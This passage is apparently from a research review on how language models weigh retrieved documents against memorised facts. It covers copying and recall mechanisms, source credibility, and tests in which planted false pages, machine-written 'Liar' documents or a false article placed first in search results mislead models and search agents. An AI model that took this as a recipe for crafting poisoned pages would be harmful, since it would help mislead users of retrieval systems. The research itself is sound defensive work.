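Removing the heads chosen on capital cities worked less well for other facts. On questions about which country something belongs to, it raised GPT-2 XL's use of memory from 37.2% to 50.9%. On Natural Questions with five retrieved passages, pruning improved the models' recall of correct answers by an average of 6.2%, but the aim there was to make the models use the passages more, so this result is not evidence that pruning protects against a false passage. The researchers did not measure how removing the heads affected the models' other abilities.

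### The same head can change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that whether a head supports memory or context can vary with the kind of document, so controlling a model takes more than finding a fixed list of heads. They compared prompts containing one false sentence with prompts containing a fluent paragraph that supported the same false claim, mostly in Gemma-2b, a small Google model.

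For the single sentence, they picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the document's answer. The table shows how many percentage points that probability changed when they removed each head.

| Head (layer, number) | One false sentence | Supporting paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +18 | +4 |
| 15, 6 | +16 | +8 |
| 9, 3 | +13 | −17 |
| 13, 5 | +11 | −13 |

Removing either of the last two heads made the model more likely to follow a single false sentence but less likely to follow a false paragraph. (The paper calls all four "context heads", although by Jin and colleagues' definition, a head is a memory head if removing it makes the model more likely to give the document's answer.) A head's effect depends on the information it receives from earlier layers, and that information is different when the model reads a paragraph instead of a sentence.

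This also makes it risky to combine changes that work separately. With a false paragraph in the prompt, the unmodified model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.03. Changing the most useful head raised this to 0.12 and changing the top three raised it to 0.24, but changing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues explain how this can happen using a mathematical analysis of a two-layer network. Removing its first head stops the second from copying, and the second then recalls the fact instead. If a researcher also removes the second head because it was copying in the original run, the network loses the source of the correct answer.

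Their method, JuICE, runs the model twice to avoid this problem. The first run records the outputs of a few heads that helped with both kinds of conflict, and the second adds or subtracts scaled copies of those outputs. They used four example prompts to choose the heads. The results for Gemma-2b, averaged over six kinds of fact, show the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Method | No conflict | One false sentence | False paragraph |
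|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to use memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Jin and colleagues' pruning | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

The correct answer was evidently still available inside the network after the false paragraph had reduced accuracy almost to zero. In Llama 3, the instruction raised accuracy from 11.0% to 70.1% when the false text was a single sentence, but only from 0.4% to 3.7% when it was a paragraph. Commercial models showed a similar weakness when researchers replaced blunt sentences with plausible passages.

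Every contradicting document in this test was false, so pushing the model towards memory was always right. JuICE can also push a model towards its context, but someone has to choose the direction. In a live system, choosing correctly still requires solving the original problem of telling whether the document is true.

### Parts that hold copying or recall back

In the bridge example, the two routes are independent, so copying adds points to 1937 without changing the 3 points for 1932. But some parts of the network seem to affect the balance by suppressing one of the routes.

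In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied entropy neurons, which mainly affect how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens and have little effect on which token ranks first. The researchers held 12 of these neurons at their average activity in the last layer of Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model. The model then copied from the context slightly more often, which suggests that the neurons normally limit copying.

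Disabling the 12 neurons had a small effect. Of the cases in which the model had given its memorised answer, 0.4% switched to the answer in the context, compared with 0.2% when the researchers disabled randomly chosen neurons. Of the cases in which it had given neither answer, 2.5% switched to the context, compared with 0.3% for the random neurons. Disabling the 12 neurons changed more answers overall than disabling about 99% of the random sets, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the effect is too small to explain why models usually follow a false document.

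Context affects recall more strongly than recall affects context. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. In one test, they gave Gemma-3-12B a false sentence about a building's location, then asked which country the building was in. The question either named the building or showed a photograph of it. The model gave the memorised country 2% of the time when it had the name and 83% of the time when it had the photograph. The test included only buildings that the model could recognise and place correctly.

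To explain the difference, they blocked the entity's name in the question from attending to the false sentence, and the memorised answer became much more probable. When they kept the block but restored the feed-forward outputs at the name to their values from the unblocked run, most of that increase disappeared. The false sentence had therefore been acting largely through the feed-forward layers. Similarly, when the words "Kellmere Bridge" in the question attend to the page, the page could weaken the recall of 1932 before the copying heads raise the score for 1937.

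Blocking attention changed little with photographs. Paraselli and colleagues argue that a model needs more layers to identify a building from an image, and that the feed-forward layers have supplied the memorised fact by then.

Damping the heads that copy from a retrieved page may not correct the answer if the page has also suppressed the model's recall. Suppose the page lowers the score of the correct year, 1932, from 3 to 1 and raises the score of the false year, 1937, to 4. The false year then has a probability of 0.95. Damping the copying heads enough to lower its score by 2 points reduces that probability only to 0.73. The model would still probably give the wrong answer, because damping doesn't restore the score of 1932.

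The size of the effect varied between models. Ministral-3-8B gave the memorised country 89% of the time even when the question named the building, and Gemma-3-27B showed little difference between names and photographs. The researchers traced the mechanism only in models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and only on the kinds of fact where the difference was largest.

### Where copying happens

In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (September 2026), He, Liu and colleagues examined copying when the model had no competing memory. They gave Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model from Alibaba, short texts such as one stating that Einstein is a friend, then asked who the friend was. They used 100 names and let the model attend to the name only within a chosen window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers.

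Windows in the first half of the network produced no correct answers. Success peaked in windows around layer 20 and again near the end, with a dip around layer 24. Blocking attention to the name in these two groups of windows also caused the most failures, so the two groups were both sufficient and necessary for most of the copying.

The model also relied on the words around the name, not just the final position. When the researchers stopped those words from attending to the name, the model often failed to reproduce it exactly. Almost half the time it wrote something related, such as "George" for "Orwell". With some texts it wrote something unrelated, such as "Mouse" for "Nobel". Allowing this attention in just two early layers repaired much of the damage. A further test found that the surrounding words rarely stored the name themselves. In two of the five kinds of text, they helped later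 positions direct enough attention to it.

Studies of conflict between memory and context also point to the second half of the network. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL's attention mostly extracts the answer in layers 24 to 48, the second half of that model. In *Memory vs. Context*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) converted the intermediate lists of 31 models into word scores after each layer. In every model family, a clear gap between the scores of the memorised answer and the one in the prompt appeared only in the second half. These results don't explain why a model follows one route over the other, but they make it unlikely that it settles the conflict as soon as it processes the false sentence.

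### Copying is easier to induce than recall

Yu and colleagues had found it easier to make a model copy than to make it remember. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson tested this asymmetry with a different method in *To Copy or Not to Copy* (January 2026). They wrote two kinds of sentence containing the same wrong answer. For Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, one sentence placed the ridge in the Americas and the other mentioned the Americas only as a source of heirloom seeds. A model has reason to copy the answer only from the first.

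They averaged the model's internal lists over 7,642 such pairs and subtracted one average from the other:

v = average for irrelevant sentences − average for relevant sentences

The result, v, is a direction in the model's internal numbers that runs from copying towards recall. During a new question they added a multiple of it at a chosen layer and word:

new list = old list + α · v

A positive α pushes the model towards recall from memory, and a negative α pushes it towards copying from the context. The tests used three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and questions for which each model could produce both the true answer and the false one.

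| | Inducing copying | Restoring recall |
|---|---|---|
| Strength that worked best (α) | −3 | +30 |
| Where it worked | At the subject, the false answer or the last word | Only at the false answer |
| Effect on fluency | Small | Sharp drops |
| Best success rate, Gemma2-2B on PopQA | 34% | 66% |

Inducing copying took a tenth of the strength needed to restore recall, worked from more positions and damaged the text less. However, restoring recall produced the intended answer about twice as often. At a strength of 100 in either direction, the models' output became incoherent.

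Attention measurements suggest why the position of the push matters. When Farahani and colleagues pushed the model towards recall at the false answer, later layers attended less to that word and more to the subject of the question, and the model then ranked the true answer above the false one. The same push at the subject or the last word reduced copying but did not bring the true answer back. The researchers conclude that the model has already accepted the context by the last word.

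Part of the asymmetry may come from the setup. The prompt told the models to copy an answer from the context whenever it contained one, so pushing them towards recall meant overcoming that instruction as well as their tendency to copy. The tests in the two directions also used different kinds of text, confident false statements in one and vague mentions in the other, so the tenfold difference doesn't show how much stronger copying is in general. Jin and colleagues' pruning moved models about as far towards memory as towards context, which suggests that the asymmetry depends partly on the method.

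### From single words to retrieved pages

All these experiments need access to a model's weights and internal values, which outsiders don't have for products such as Claude or GPT-5.5. Most of the experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A larger model could use the same two routes, but there is little reason to assume it has a counterpart to any particular head or multiplier.

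Even among open models, the balance between the routes shifts easily. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capital-city experiment on their 31 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, and added five other kinds of fact. Changing only the form of the question altered the share of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points in Qwen3-14B (the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80). The largest difference was between a plain question and an unfinished sentence that the model had to complete, "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

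Irrelevant text had effects that are hard to explain. Pythia-2.8b followed the false sentence 29% of the time when the question came straight after it, but 93% of the time when the researchers inserted about 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the two. In other model families, the same insertion often lowered the rate, by up to 39 points. A fluent paragraph supporting the false claim had a more predictable effect: it increased the probability of the false answer in all 31 models, typically by 19 points compared with the single sentence.

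Such sensitivity is a problem for applying the head experiments to RAG, where a prompt may contain several long passages that repeat, qualify or contradict a claim. Li and colleagues saw heads reverse their effect when the context was a paragraph instead of a sentence, so another reversal is quite possible when the context is a set of web pages. Farahani and colleagues say they did not test realistic retrieved documents.

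The short answers also simplify the task. When the answer is a single token, as a city or a year can be, one comparison of scores determines it. A search summary might instead say that a local-history page gives 1937 while other sources give 1932. The model has to use both routes to write that, and an intervention that suppresses copying could remove the accurate report of what the page says along with the error.

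### What in training could produce the habit

The experiments show where in the network copying happens, but not why training makes it so strong. Three causes are plausible, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Language models learn to copy from context because ordinary text repeats itself. A model is trained to predict the next token, and a name or date that has appeared once in an article is likely to appear again. Copying from earlier text therefore helps reduce prediction errors, even when a name is new to the model. Recalling stored facts also reduces errors, so the same training should strengthen both copying and recall.

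Li and colleagues show how this could happen in their two-layer network. It has two tasks, recalling a fact about a subject and repeating the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. They prove that, in a simplified version, ordinary training can produce a single attention head that does both. When a prompt triggers both tasks, the network gives the remembered answer if

e^a · c < e^b · d

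and the copied answer otherwise. Here a is how strongly the head attends to the token it could copy, and c is how strongly it then promotes that token. For recall, b is the attention to the subject and d is how strongly the head promotes the stored fact. Attention enters through an exponential, so if everything else is equal, raising a by 1 makes the copying side about 2.7 times as large.

The proof supports the idea that copying and recall can develop together, but it applies to a network far simpler than any real language model. None of these studies ran a more direct test, which would be to train otherwise identical models on text with different amounts of repetition and compare how often they follow a false sentence.

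Yu and colleagues counted how often each country appeared in Pythia's training text and found that models kept the memorised capital more often for countries that appeared frequently. The models were also less likely to copy a false city that was common in that text. Fouilhé and colleagues found the same pattern for countries in 17 of their 31 models, but it disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Those models were trained on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, and may have learned even rare capitals well. Alternatively, the general word frequencies the researchers used may have been a poor substitute for the real training data.

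Larger models also gave more answers from memory overall, though partly because they had memorised more facts to begin with. The smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test even without a false sentence in the prompt.

The second possible cause is tuning on reading comprehension. After initial training, developers often train models further on passages paired with questions and answers. If the passage always contains the right answer, the model never benefits from ignoring the passage. The best evidence still comes from Longpre and colleagues' T5 models, which relied more on memory after training with less relevant passages, but those models are old.

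Fouilhé and colleagues compared base versions of newer models with versions that had gone through post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or to reason. The table gives the change in the share of memorised answers, in percentage points.

| Post-trained version | Capital cities | Average over six kinds of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −10.0 | −12.7 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct | +41.4 | +20.9 |
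| Ministral-3 Reasoning | −13.8 | −5.0 |

Post-training made two of the three groups defer more to the prompt and the third considerably less, which counts against the claim that it always teaches deference. These results also can't isolate the effect of training on reading comprehension, because post-training combines many kinds of examples and rewards.

A small experiment suggests how later training could have this effect without changing the facts stored in a model. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network on invented facts about 256 subjects. The network could recall the facts in the format used in training, but scored near zero when it had to infer from a few examples which fact to give. Further training on half of the subjects fixed this for the other half too. They infer that the network had learned a new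 way to retrieve facts it had already stored. The experiment contained no false documents, so it supports the mechanism only by analogy.

The third possible cause is reinforcement learning with search, which rewards a model when its final answer is correct. Suppose the retrieved pages give the right answer for 95 of every 100 training questions, and the model's memory is right 60% of the time, regardless of whether the pages are right. A model that always follows the pages earns 95 rewards. One that recognised every bad page and used its memory instead would earn only 3 more, so training would only weakly reinforce telling good pages from bad ones. The reinforcement would be stronger if the training pages contained more errors.

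This explanation remains untested. The search agents in *RAG-Stress* differed from the other systems in more than their training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training. A proper test would give one model the same false passages before and after reinforcement learning, then repeat the training with a larger share of false pages to see whether the habit weakens.

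## How true and false documents are weighed against each other

In most of the experiments so far, one document contradicted a model's memory. But a search usually returns several documents, and these can also contradict each other, which is called an inter-context conflict. For example, a county archive's page might give 1932 for the Kellmere Bridge while the local-history page gives 1937. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much each page should change a careful reader's mind, which provides a standard for judging what models do.

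### How a careful reader would weigh the pages

Suppose the bridge opened in either 1932 or 1937, and the reader starts by giving 1937 a probability of 10%. Each source is right 80% of the time. The calculation is simplest with odds, the probability of 1937 divided by the probability of 1932. For each source that gives 1937,

new odds = old odds × r / (1 − r)

where r is the probability that the source is right. The reader's starting odds are 10/90, or 1/9. A source that is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to give 1937 if that is the true year as if it is not, so one such source multiplies the odds by 4. A source that gives 1932 divides them by 4.

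| Pages found | Odds for 1937 | Probability of 1937 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/9 | 10% |
| One for 1937 | 4/9 | 31% |
| Two independent pages for 1937 | 16/9 | 64% |
| Three independent pages for 1937 | 64/9 | 88% |
| Three copies of one page for 1937 | 4/9 | 31% |
| One for 1937 and one for 1932 | 1/9 | 10% |

Copies of a page add no evidence for the year it gives, because they would repeat that year whether it was right or wrong. Pages are independent if their errors have separate causes, as when two historians consult different records. The Pravda sites republish material from elsewhere, so their many pages come from far fewer independent sources.

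A reader often can't tell whether one page copied another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second page copied the first. If 1937 is right, the probability that both pages give 1937 is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.72. If 1932 is right, it is 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.12. The first probability is 6 times the second, so the two pages multiply the odds of 1937 by 6. That brings its probability to 40%, which is much closer to the 31% for one page than to the 64% for two independent pages.

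Better sources deserve more weight. An archive that is right 95% of the time changes the odds that a claim is true by a factor of 19, while a page that is right 60% of the time changes them by a factor of only 1.5. At least eight independent pages of the weaker kind would have to contradict the archive to outweigh it. Features such as a confident tone or a close match with the question should count in a page's favor only if they are more common in true pages than in false ones.

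### How often search results disagree

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, measured how often ordinary searches return conflicting answers. They took 1,510 factual questions that each had one definite answer, collected up to ten Google results for each, and asked crowd workers to identify the different answers in the results. For about 25% of the questions, the workers found at least two. For example, results for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album pointed to 2003, 2011 and the end of the 2010s.

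Some of these conflicts don't involve a false document, because a result that answers a slightly different question also counts as a conflict. Only one worker judged each question, and a researcher who rechecked 50 of them sometimes disagreed with the worker about whether there was a conflict.

The workers' most common reason for choosing one of the conflicting answers was that most of the results supported it, followed by the trustworthiness of the source and their own knowledge. Few relied on the publication date. Following the majority is a good rule when the results are independent, but counting them doesn't establish whether they are. Counting also often gives no clear winner, since at least half of the results supported the same answer in only 29% of the conflicts.

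Models did worse on questions with conflicts. GPT-4o-mini's answer exactly matched the reference for 54.1% of the questions without a conflict and 42.5% of those with one. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 53.1% and 35.8%. Some of this gap may come from the questions themselves, since those beginning with "how" produced conflicts almost 40% of the time and may be harder anyway. Telling the models to take a majority vote raised Claude's score on questions with conflicts by about 2 points and lowered GPT-4o-mini's by about the same amount.

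### Relevance counts for more than style

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, carried out an early test of which features of a document sway a model. They used contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and found real web pages that argued for each side. The model read one paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", then had to choose an answer using only those paragraphs. Each paragraph faced at least five opponents, in both orders. Its win rate is

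win rate = comparisons in which the model gave the paragraph's answer / all its comparisons

A paragraph that faced eight opponents in both orders and prevailed in 12 of the 16 comparisons would have a win rate of 75%.

The researchers then edited the paragraphs and measured how the win rate changed. Adding scientific references or making the text more confident had little effect on the win rate or lowered it. But starting a paragraph with "The following text is about the question", followed by the question itself, raised its win rate substantially.

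That opening line adds no evidence for either answer, so it should not have changed how likely a careful reader thought each one was. A publisher can also add such a line easily. Because the retriever selects pages for relevance, a page written to match a likely question can benefit first in the ranking and again when the model chooses between pages.

The models' indifference to references is harder to judge. People often treat references as a sign of care, but a model that can't open them can't tell real ones from invented ones. The experiment, which tested models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, also left out web addresses and publication dates. Its questions had no agreed answers, so a high win rate shows that a paragraph was persuasive, not that it misled the model.

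### Source labels and repetition

When models do see who published a claim, they take it into account. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested this with 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model received two tables about an invented person, building, event or other subject. The tables differed in only one detail, such as the person's nationality, and the model had to choose between them. Because the subjects were fictional, the models could not answer from memory.

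The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources, such as the civil registry of a fictional town, a local newspaper called the *Herald*, a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505 or a person with an ordinary name. They measured a model's preference as

preference = P(A with labels) − P(A without labels)

where P(A) is the probability the model gives to the first table's version. If a model gives that version a probability of 0.55 without labels, and 0.80 when a registry supports it and a social media user supports the other, the registry's advantage is 0.25. The subtraction removes any preference for the detail itself. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders.

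All 13 models preferred a table with any named source to one marked "No source available". Among named sources, the models overall ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of them ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

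Much of this ranking is sensible. A civil registry should be more reliable on a resident's date of birth than a stranger online. But the models were given only the source's name, which anyone can put on a page. A basic RAG prompt with no publisher field would not include even that. A large following is also weak evidence that an account is right about a particular fact.

Schuster and colleagues report that repeating information from less credible sources could undo these preferences and make models favour it over information from more credible ones. Several independent weak sources can rightly outweigh a stronger one, but repeating the same source adds no evidence. The researchers treat the effect as a bias and reduced it by up to 79.2% with further training.

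Some models also gave little probability to the answer that a question can't be answered. With two unlabelled tables about an unknown person, a careful reader would give each version a 50% chance and choose that answer. When it was available, OLMo-2 32B gave it a probability of only 0.2% and Llama 3.1 8B gave it 1.5%, but Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59.4%.

A model's stated preferences are an imperfect guide to its choices. Wan and colleagues asked models to rate single paragraphs from 1 to 5 for how convincing they were, and the ratings had little correlation with the paragraphs' win rates. The match was better for source labels, where the stated preference was the same as in the models' choices but stronger in 139 of 195 comparisons, and the opposite in 38.

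### Political claims and Reddit posts

These experiments controlled the documents closely, but *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used messier evidence. Its dataset, RAGuard, contains 2,648 claims made by US presidential candidates between 2000 and 2024 and rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The researchers kept only claims with a clear rating and reduced the ratings to true or false. They then searched Reddit for each claim and collected 16,331 posts in total.

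To label each post, they asked GPT-4 to judge the claim using only that post. They called the post supporting if GPT-4 reached the right verdict (16.4% of posts), misleading if it reached the wrong one (11.1%), and unrelated if it found that the post did not bear on the claim (72.5%). Because "misleading" here means only that the post misled GPT-4, such a post may contain no false statement, and a person might easily see through it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly produced the same labels on a sample, so the labels do not just reflect GPT-4's peculiarities.

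Eight models then judged the claims with and without posts. Prompts with posts included a warning that the posts were "NOT ALWAYS relevant or correct" and an instruction to the model to use its own judgment. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model | No posts | Top post retrieved | Top five retrieved | Posts collected for the claim | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
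| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 52.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 50.1 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 51.6 | 26.9 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 51.9 | 33.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 61.1 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 52.4 | 30.6 |
| OLMo-1B | 56.9 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 53.9 | 44.0 |

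"Worse than zero-shot" means that a model gave fewer correct verdicts with posts than without them. ("Zero-shot" usually means that the prompt contains no worked examples, but these prompts all contained two.) All eight models did worse in every column, though some losses were small with ordinary retrieval. With the top five posts, DeepSeek lost 12 points, but o4-mini lost about half a point, or 14 claims, and the researchers give no margins of error.

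The corpus also consisted entirely of Reddit posts. A system that could retrieve PolitiFact's own articles, or the statistics behind a claim, might well do better than one with no documents. The results show that searching a poor corpus can be worse than not searching, but they don't show that retrieval generally makes models worse at checking political claims.

Misleading posts probably caused only part of the drop in accuracy. Claude's accuracy fell by 22 points, from 74.5% to 52.6%, when it received the posts collected for each claim. If every post counted equally, the 11% that were misleading would explain only about 4 of those points. Unrelated posts, which a careful reader would ignore, seem to have caused much of the rest. Llama 3's accuracy fell to 50.2% with unrelated posts alone. The models also had to reply with just "TRUE" or "FALSE", so those that don't reason before answering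 couldn't explain why a post was irrelevant.

In one example, all the systems shown correctly accepted a claim about job growth when given no posts, but rejected it after reading a post that falsely compared California's job growth with the national average. In other cases, models mistook an opinion or a similar number for evidence. One used a frustrated question about whether it is normal "to be taxed this much" to confirm a tax increase, and another used a post about an unrelated cost of 300 million dollars to support a figure of 300 billion.

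A misleading post sometimes led a model to the wrong verdict even when it appeared alongside true ones. In one example, GPT-4o wrongly rejected a true claim, then corrected itself after reading a post that supported it. When the researchers added a misleading post alongside supporting ones, GPT-4o rejected the claim again.

Four people also judged 64 of the claims, first from general knowledge and then again after reading one post per claim. The models did worse with the posts, whereas the two people who knew little about politics became more accurate and the two with PhD-level expertise in related fields stayed consistently accurate.

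This comparison favoured the people in several ways. The researchers had chosen the 20 misleading posts because they fooled a language model rather than people. The participants had already recorded a verdict before seeing the post, which may have made them less willing to change it, whereas the models judged each claim afresh. Their instructions also explained in more detail than the models' warning that posts could be supporting, misleading or irrelevant. Four people are also too few to represent readers, and the paper's ethics checklist describes the participants as members of the research team. The study shows that people can resist posts that mislead models, but it doesn't establish how much better they are at weighing evidence.

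### Health advice with one document

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) controlled the mixture of documents more closely than RAGuard, which mixed misleading posts with many irrelevant ones. It used questions from two rounds of the shared task on health misinformation that the Copenhagen team had entered. The 22 questions from 2020 were about COVID-19, and the 27 from 2021 were about other treatments, such as whether duct tape removes warts. Human assessors had already identified web pages that agreed with the medical evidence and others that contradicted it.

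The researchers added false documents written by a language model. For one type, which they call "Liar" documents, the model received only the question and the wrong answer it had to defend. The table shows how often each system answered the 2021 questions correctly with no document or with a single one.

| Model | No document | Accurate web page | Harmful web page | Liar document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
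| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 0.4% |
| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 1.3% |

GPT-4.1 had the highest score without documents, but its score fell to 4.4% with a Liar document. The models resisted misinformation about COVID-19 better. On those questions, GPT-5 answered correctly 80.2% of the time with a harmful web page and 31.1% of the time with a Liar document. The researchers suggest that developers trained models more thoroughly to resist pandemic misinformation, though the training data may also have contained more corrections of it.

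Amirshahi and colleagues attribute the influence of the Liar documents to their fluent, confident writing and broad coverage. But their results suggest that fluency isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 did better with harmful pages that a language model had reworded (60.7% correct) than with the human-written originals (37.7%). Relevance may matter more, since a model wrote each Liar document to answer the exact question, much as the added opening line in the earlier experiment tied a paragraph to its question.

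The user's wording also affected the answer. Without documents, GPT-4.1 was right 92.5% of the time when the user's assumption was correct and 66.7% when it was wrong. If a treatment didn't work, the mistaken user might write that a doctor had recommended it and ask how it works. A doctor's reported advice is some evidence, so a careful reader might take it into account. But if the treatment did work, the mistaken user only expressed disbelief, which is much weaker evidence.

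### Whether true documents repair the damage

An accurate page can offset a false one, but often only partly. Amirshahi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one accurate and one false document together. For the 2021 questions in which the user's assumption was correct, the share of right answers was:

| Documents | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 92.5% |
| One Liar document | 1.7% |
| Accurate page, then Liar document | 39.1% |
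| Liar document, then accurate page | 45.0% |

By the Bayesian standard, two equally reliable sources that disagree cancel out, so a model should return to its original answer, and GPT-4.1 should have been right about 92.5% of the time. But the accurate page recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the false one. The order of the documents made little difference.

The model did much better when it received a larger number of accurate documents. In another test, it received ten passages. When eight were accurate and two were false, it answered all or nearly all of the questions correctly. When eight were Liar passages and two were accurate, it was right 4.3% of the time, even though the user's assumption was correct. The percentages rise in steps of about 4.3 points, which suggests that they are based on only 23 questions.

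One method produced all eight Liar passages from the same question and the same wrong answer, so they are closer to copies than to independent sources. Following them would be reasonable if they were independent, but the model could not have learned from the prompt that they weren't. To discount repeated claims, a model needs some information about where each passage came from.

The researchers also let a reranker choose the ten passages from the full collection. About 94% of its choices were passages that a language model had written to mislead, and GPT-4.1 answered 13% of neutrally worded 2021 questions correctly. This was partly because the collection contained six such documents for every accurate page. Few real searches would involve so high a share of misleading documents, but the relevance ranking did nothing to correct the imbalance.

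Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, found that even passages intended to be accurate could cause a model to miss a question it had answered correctly without them. She gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 49. She then gave each model three passages, of which none, one, two or all were false, and told it to rely on the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. The table shows how often each model still correctly answered the questions it had got right from memory.

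| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 58% |
| 1 | 58% | 52% |
| 2 | 54% | 42% |
| 3 | 43% | 44% |

Replacing all three false passages with clean ones raised GPT-4o's score by 19 points, but it still got 38% of the questions wrong. The clean passages probably explain much of that error rate. They were Wikipedia extracts of a few sentences, found by a word-matching search, and nobody had checked them, so some may have been irrelevant or described the misconception itself. The measure also counts any wrong or incomplete answer as an error, whether or not it matches a false passage. The difference between the first and last rows is therefore better evidence of the harm from false passages than any single row. For Llama, including one true passage with two false ones made no clear difference.

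When GPT-4o was given one false passage and two true ones, it abandoned correct answers it had given from memory in 42% of cases. A careful reader who already knew the answer would normally become more certain of it after reading the same mix. When asked how many neurons the human brain contains, the model answered about 86 billion from memory and with only true passages, but 97 billion when two of the three passages were false.

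False passages also made the models' errors sound more certain. Yigit-Sert scored the wording of each wrong answer as hedged (0), neutral (1) or definite (2). On average, GPT-4o's errors scored 1.2 points higher with one false passage, and 1.6 points higher with three, than with clean passages. One person assigned the scores, and some averages cover only about 30 answers, so the exact sizes are uncertain. But under Bayes' rule, the effect should run the other way when passages disagree, because a contradictory source should make a reader less sure of the answer it opposes. Users who take a definite tone as a sign of good evidence would trust these errors more.

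## Search agents that could check a claim and often do not

Corroboration is support for a claim from a second source whose errors would have a separate cause. In the bridge example, a search agent that has read the local-history page could look for corroboration, find the county archive's page and notice that the years differ. It might seem that an agent with unlimited searches should nearly always discover the mistake.

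To do so, it has to keep searching until it finds the archive's page, and then act on what it finds. A formula in *DRNoise* (2026), a study of research agents, separates these two steps:

P(false answer) = (1 − r) · a + r · b

Here r is the probability that the agent finds evidence against the false claim before it answers. It gives the false answer with probability a if it finds no such evidence and b if it does. Suppose the agent finds the archive's page 40% of the time, and answers 1937 in 30% of the cases where it finds the page and 90% of the cases where it doesn't. It then gives the wrong year 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%, of the time. Permission to search more can raise r if the agent uses it, but doesn't change b.

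### One false article among thousands

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested agents on four invented webs with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 sites. The articles, written by GPT-5, covered laws, organisations and events that don't exist, so that agents could not answer from memory. They also dropped any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

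An agent could run searches, each returning ten titles with snippets, and open any article in full. It had up to 100 rounds, far more than it needed. The prompt included a warning that some articles might contain errors or fabrications and advice to cross-reference sources. In half of the runs, the researchers placed one extra article, containing a detailed false claim, at the top of the first search results. All the true articles remained available.

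One question asked for the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents in financial markets. At least four independent articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million per violation. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a review that didn't exist, and said the lower figure came from an earlier draft of the law. GPT-4o searched once, read only this article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and gave the same wrong answer. Because the false article gave a reason to discount the sources that contradicted it, the agent had to find those sources and also notice that no other article mentioned the review or the change to the law.

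The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with ten runs per question in each condition.

| Model | Ordinary results | False article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models answered almost nothing correctly, with or without the false article. GPT-5 made an average of 6.45 calls to its search and reading tools with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article, so it did hardly any extra checking in response to the contradiction. The models' stated confidence stayed high as their accuracy fell. Some failures came after only one or two calls, but in one run GPT-5 made 162 calls to build a timeline of regulations and still put the events in the wrong order.

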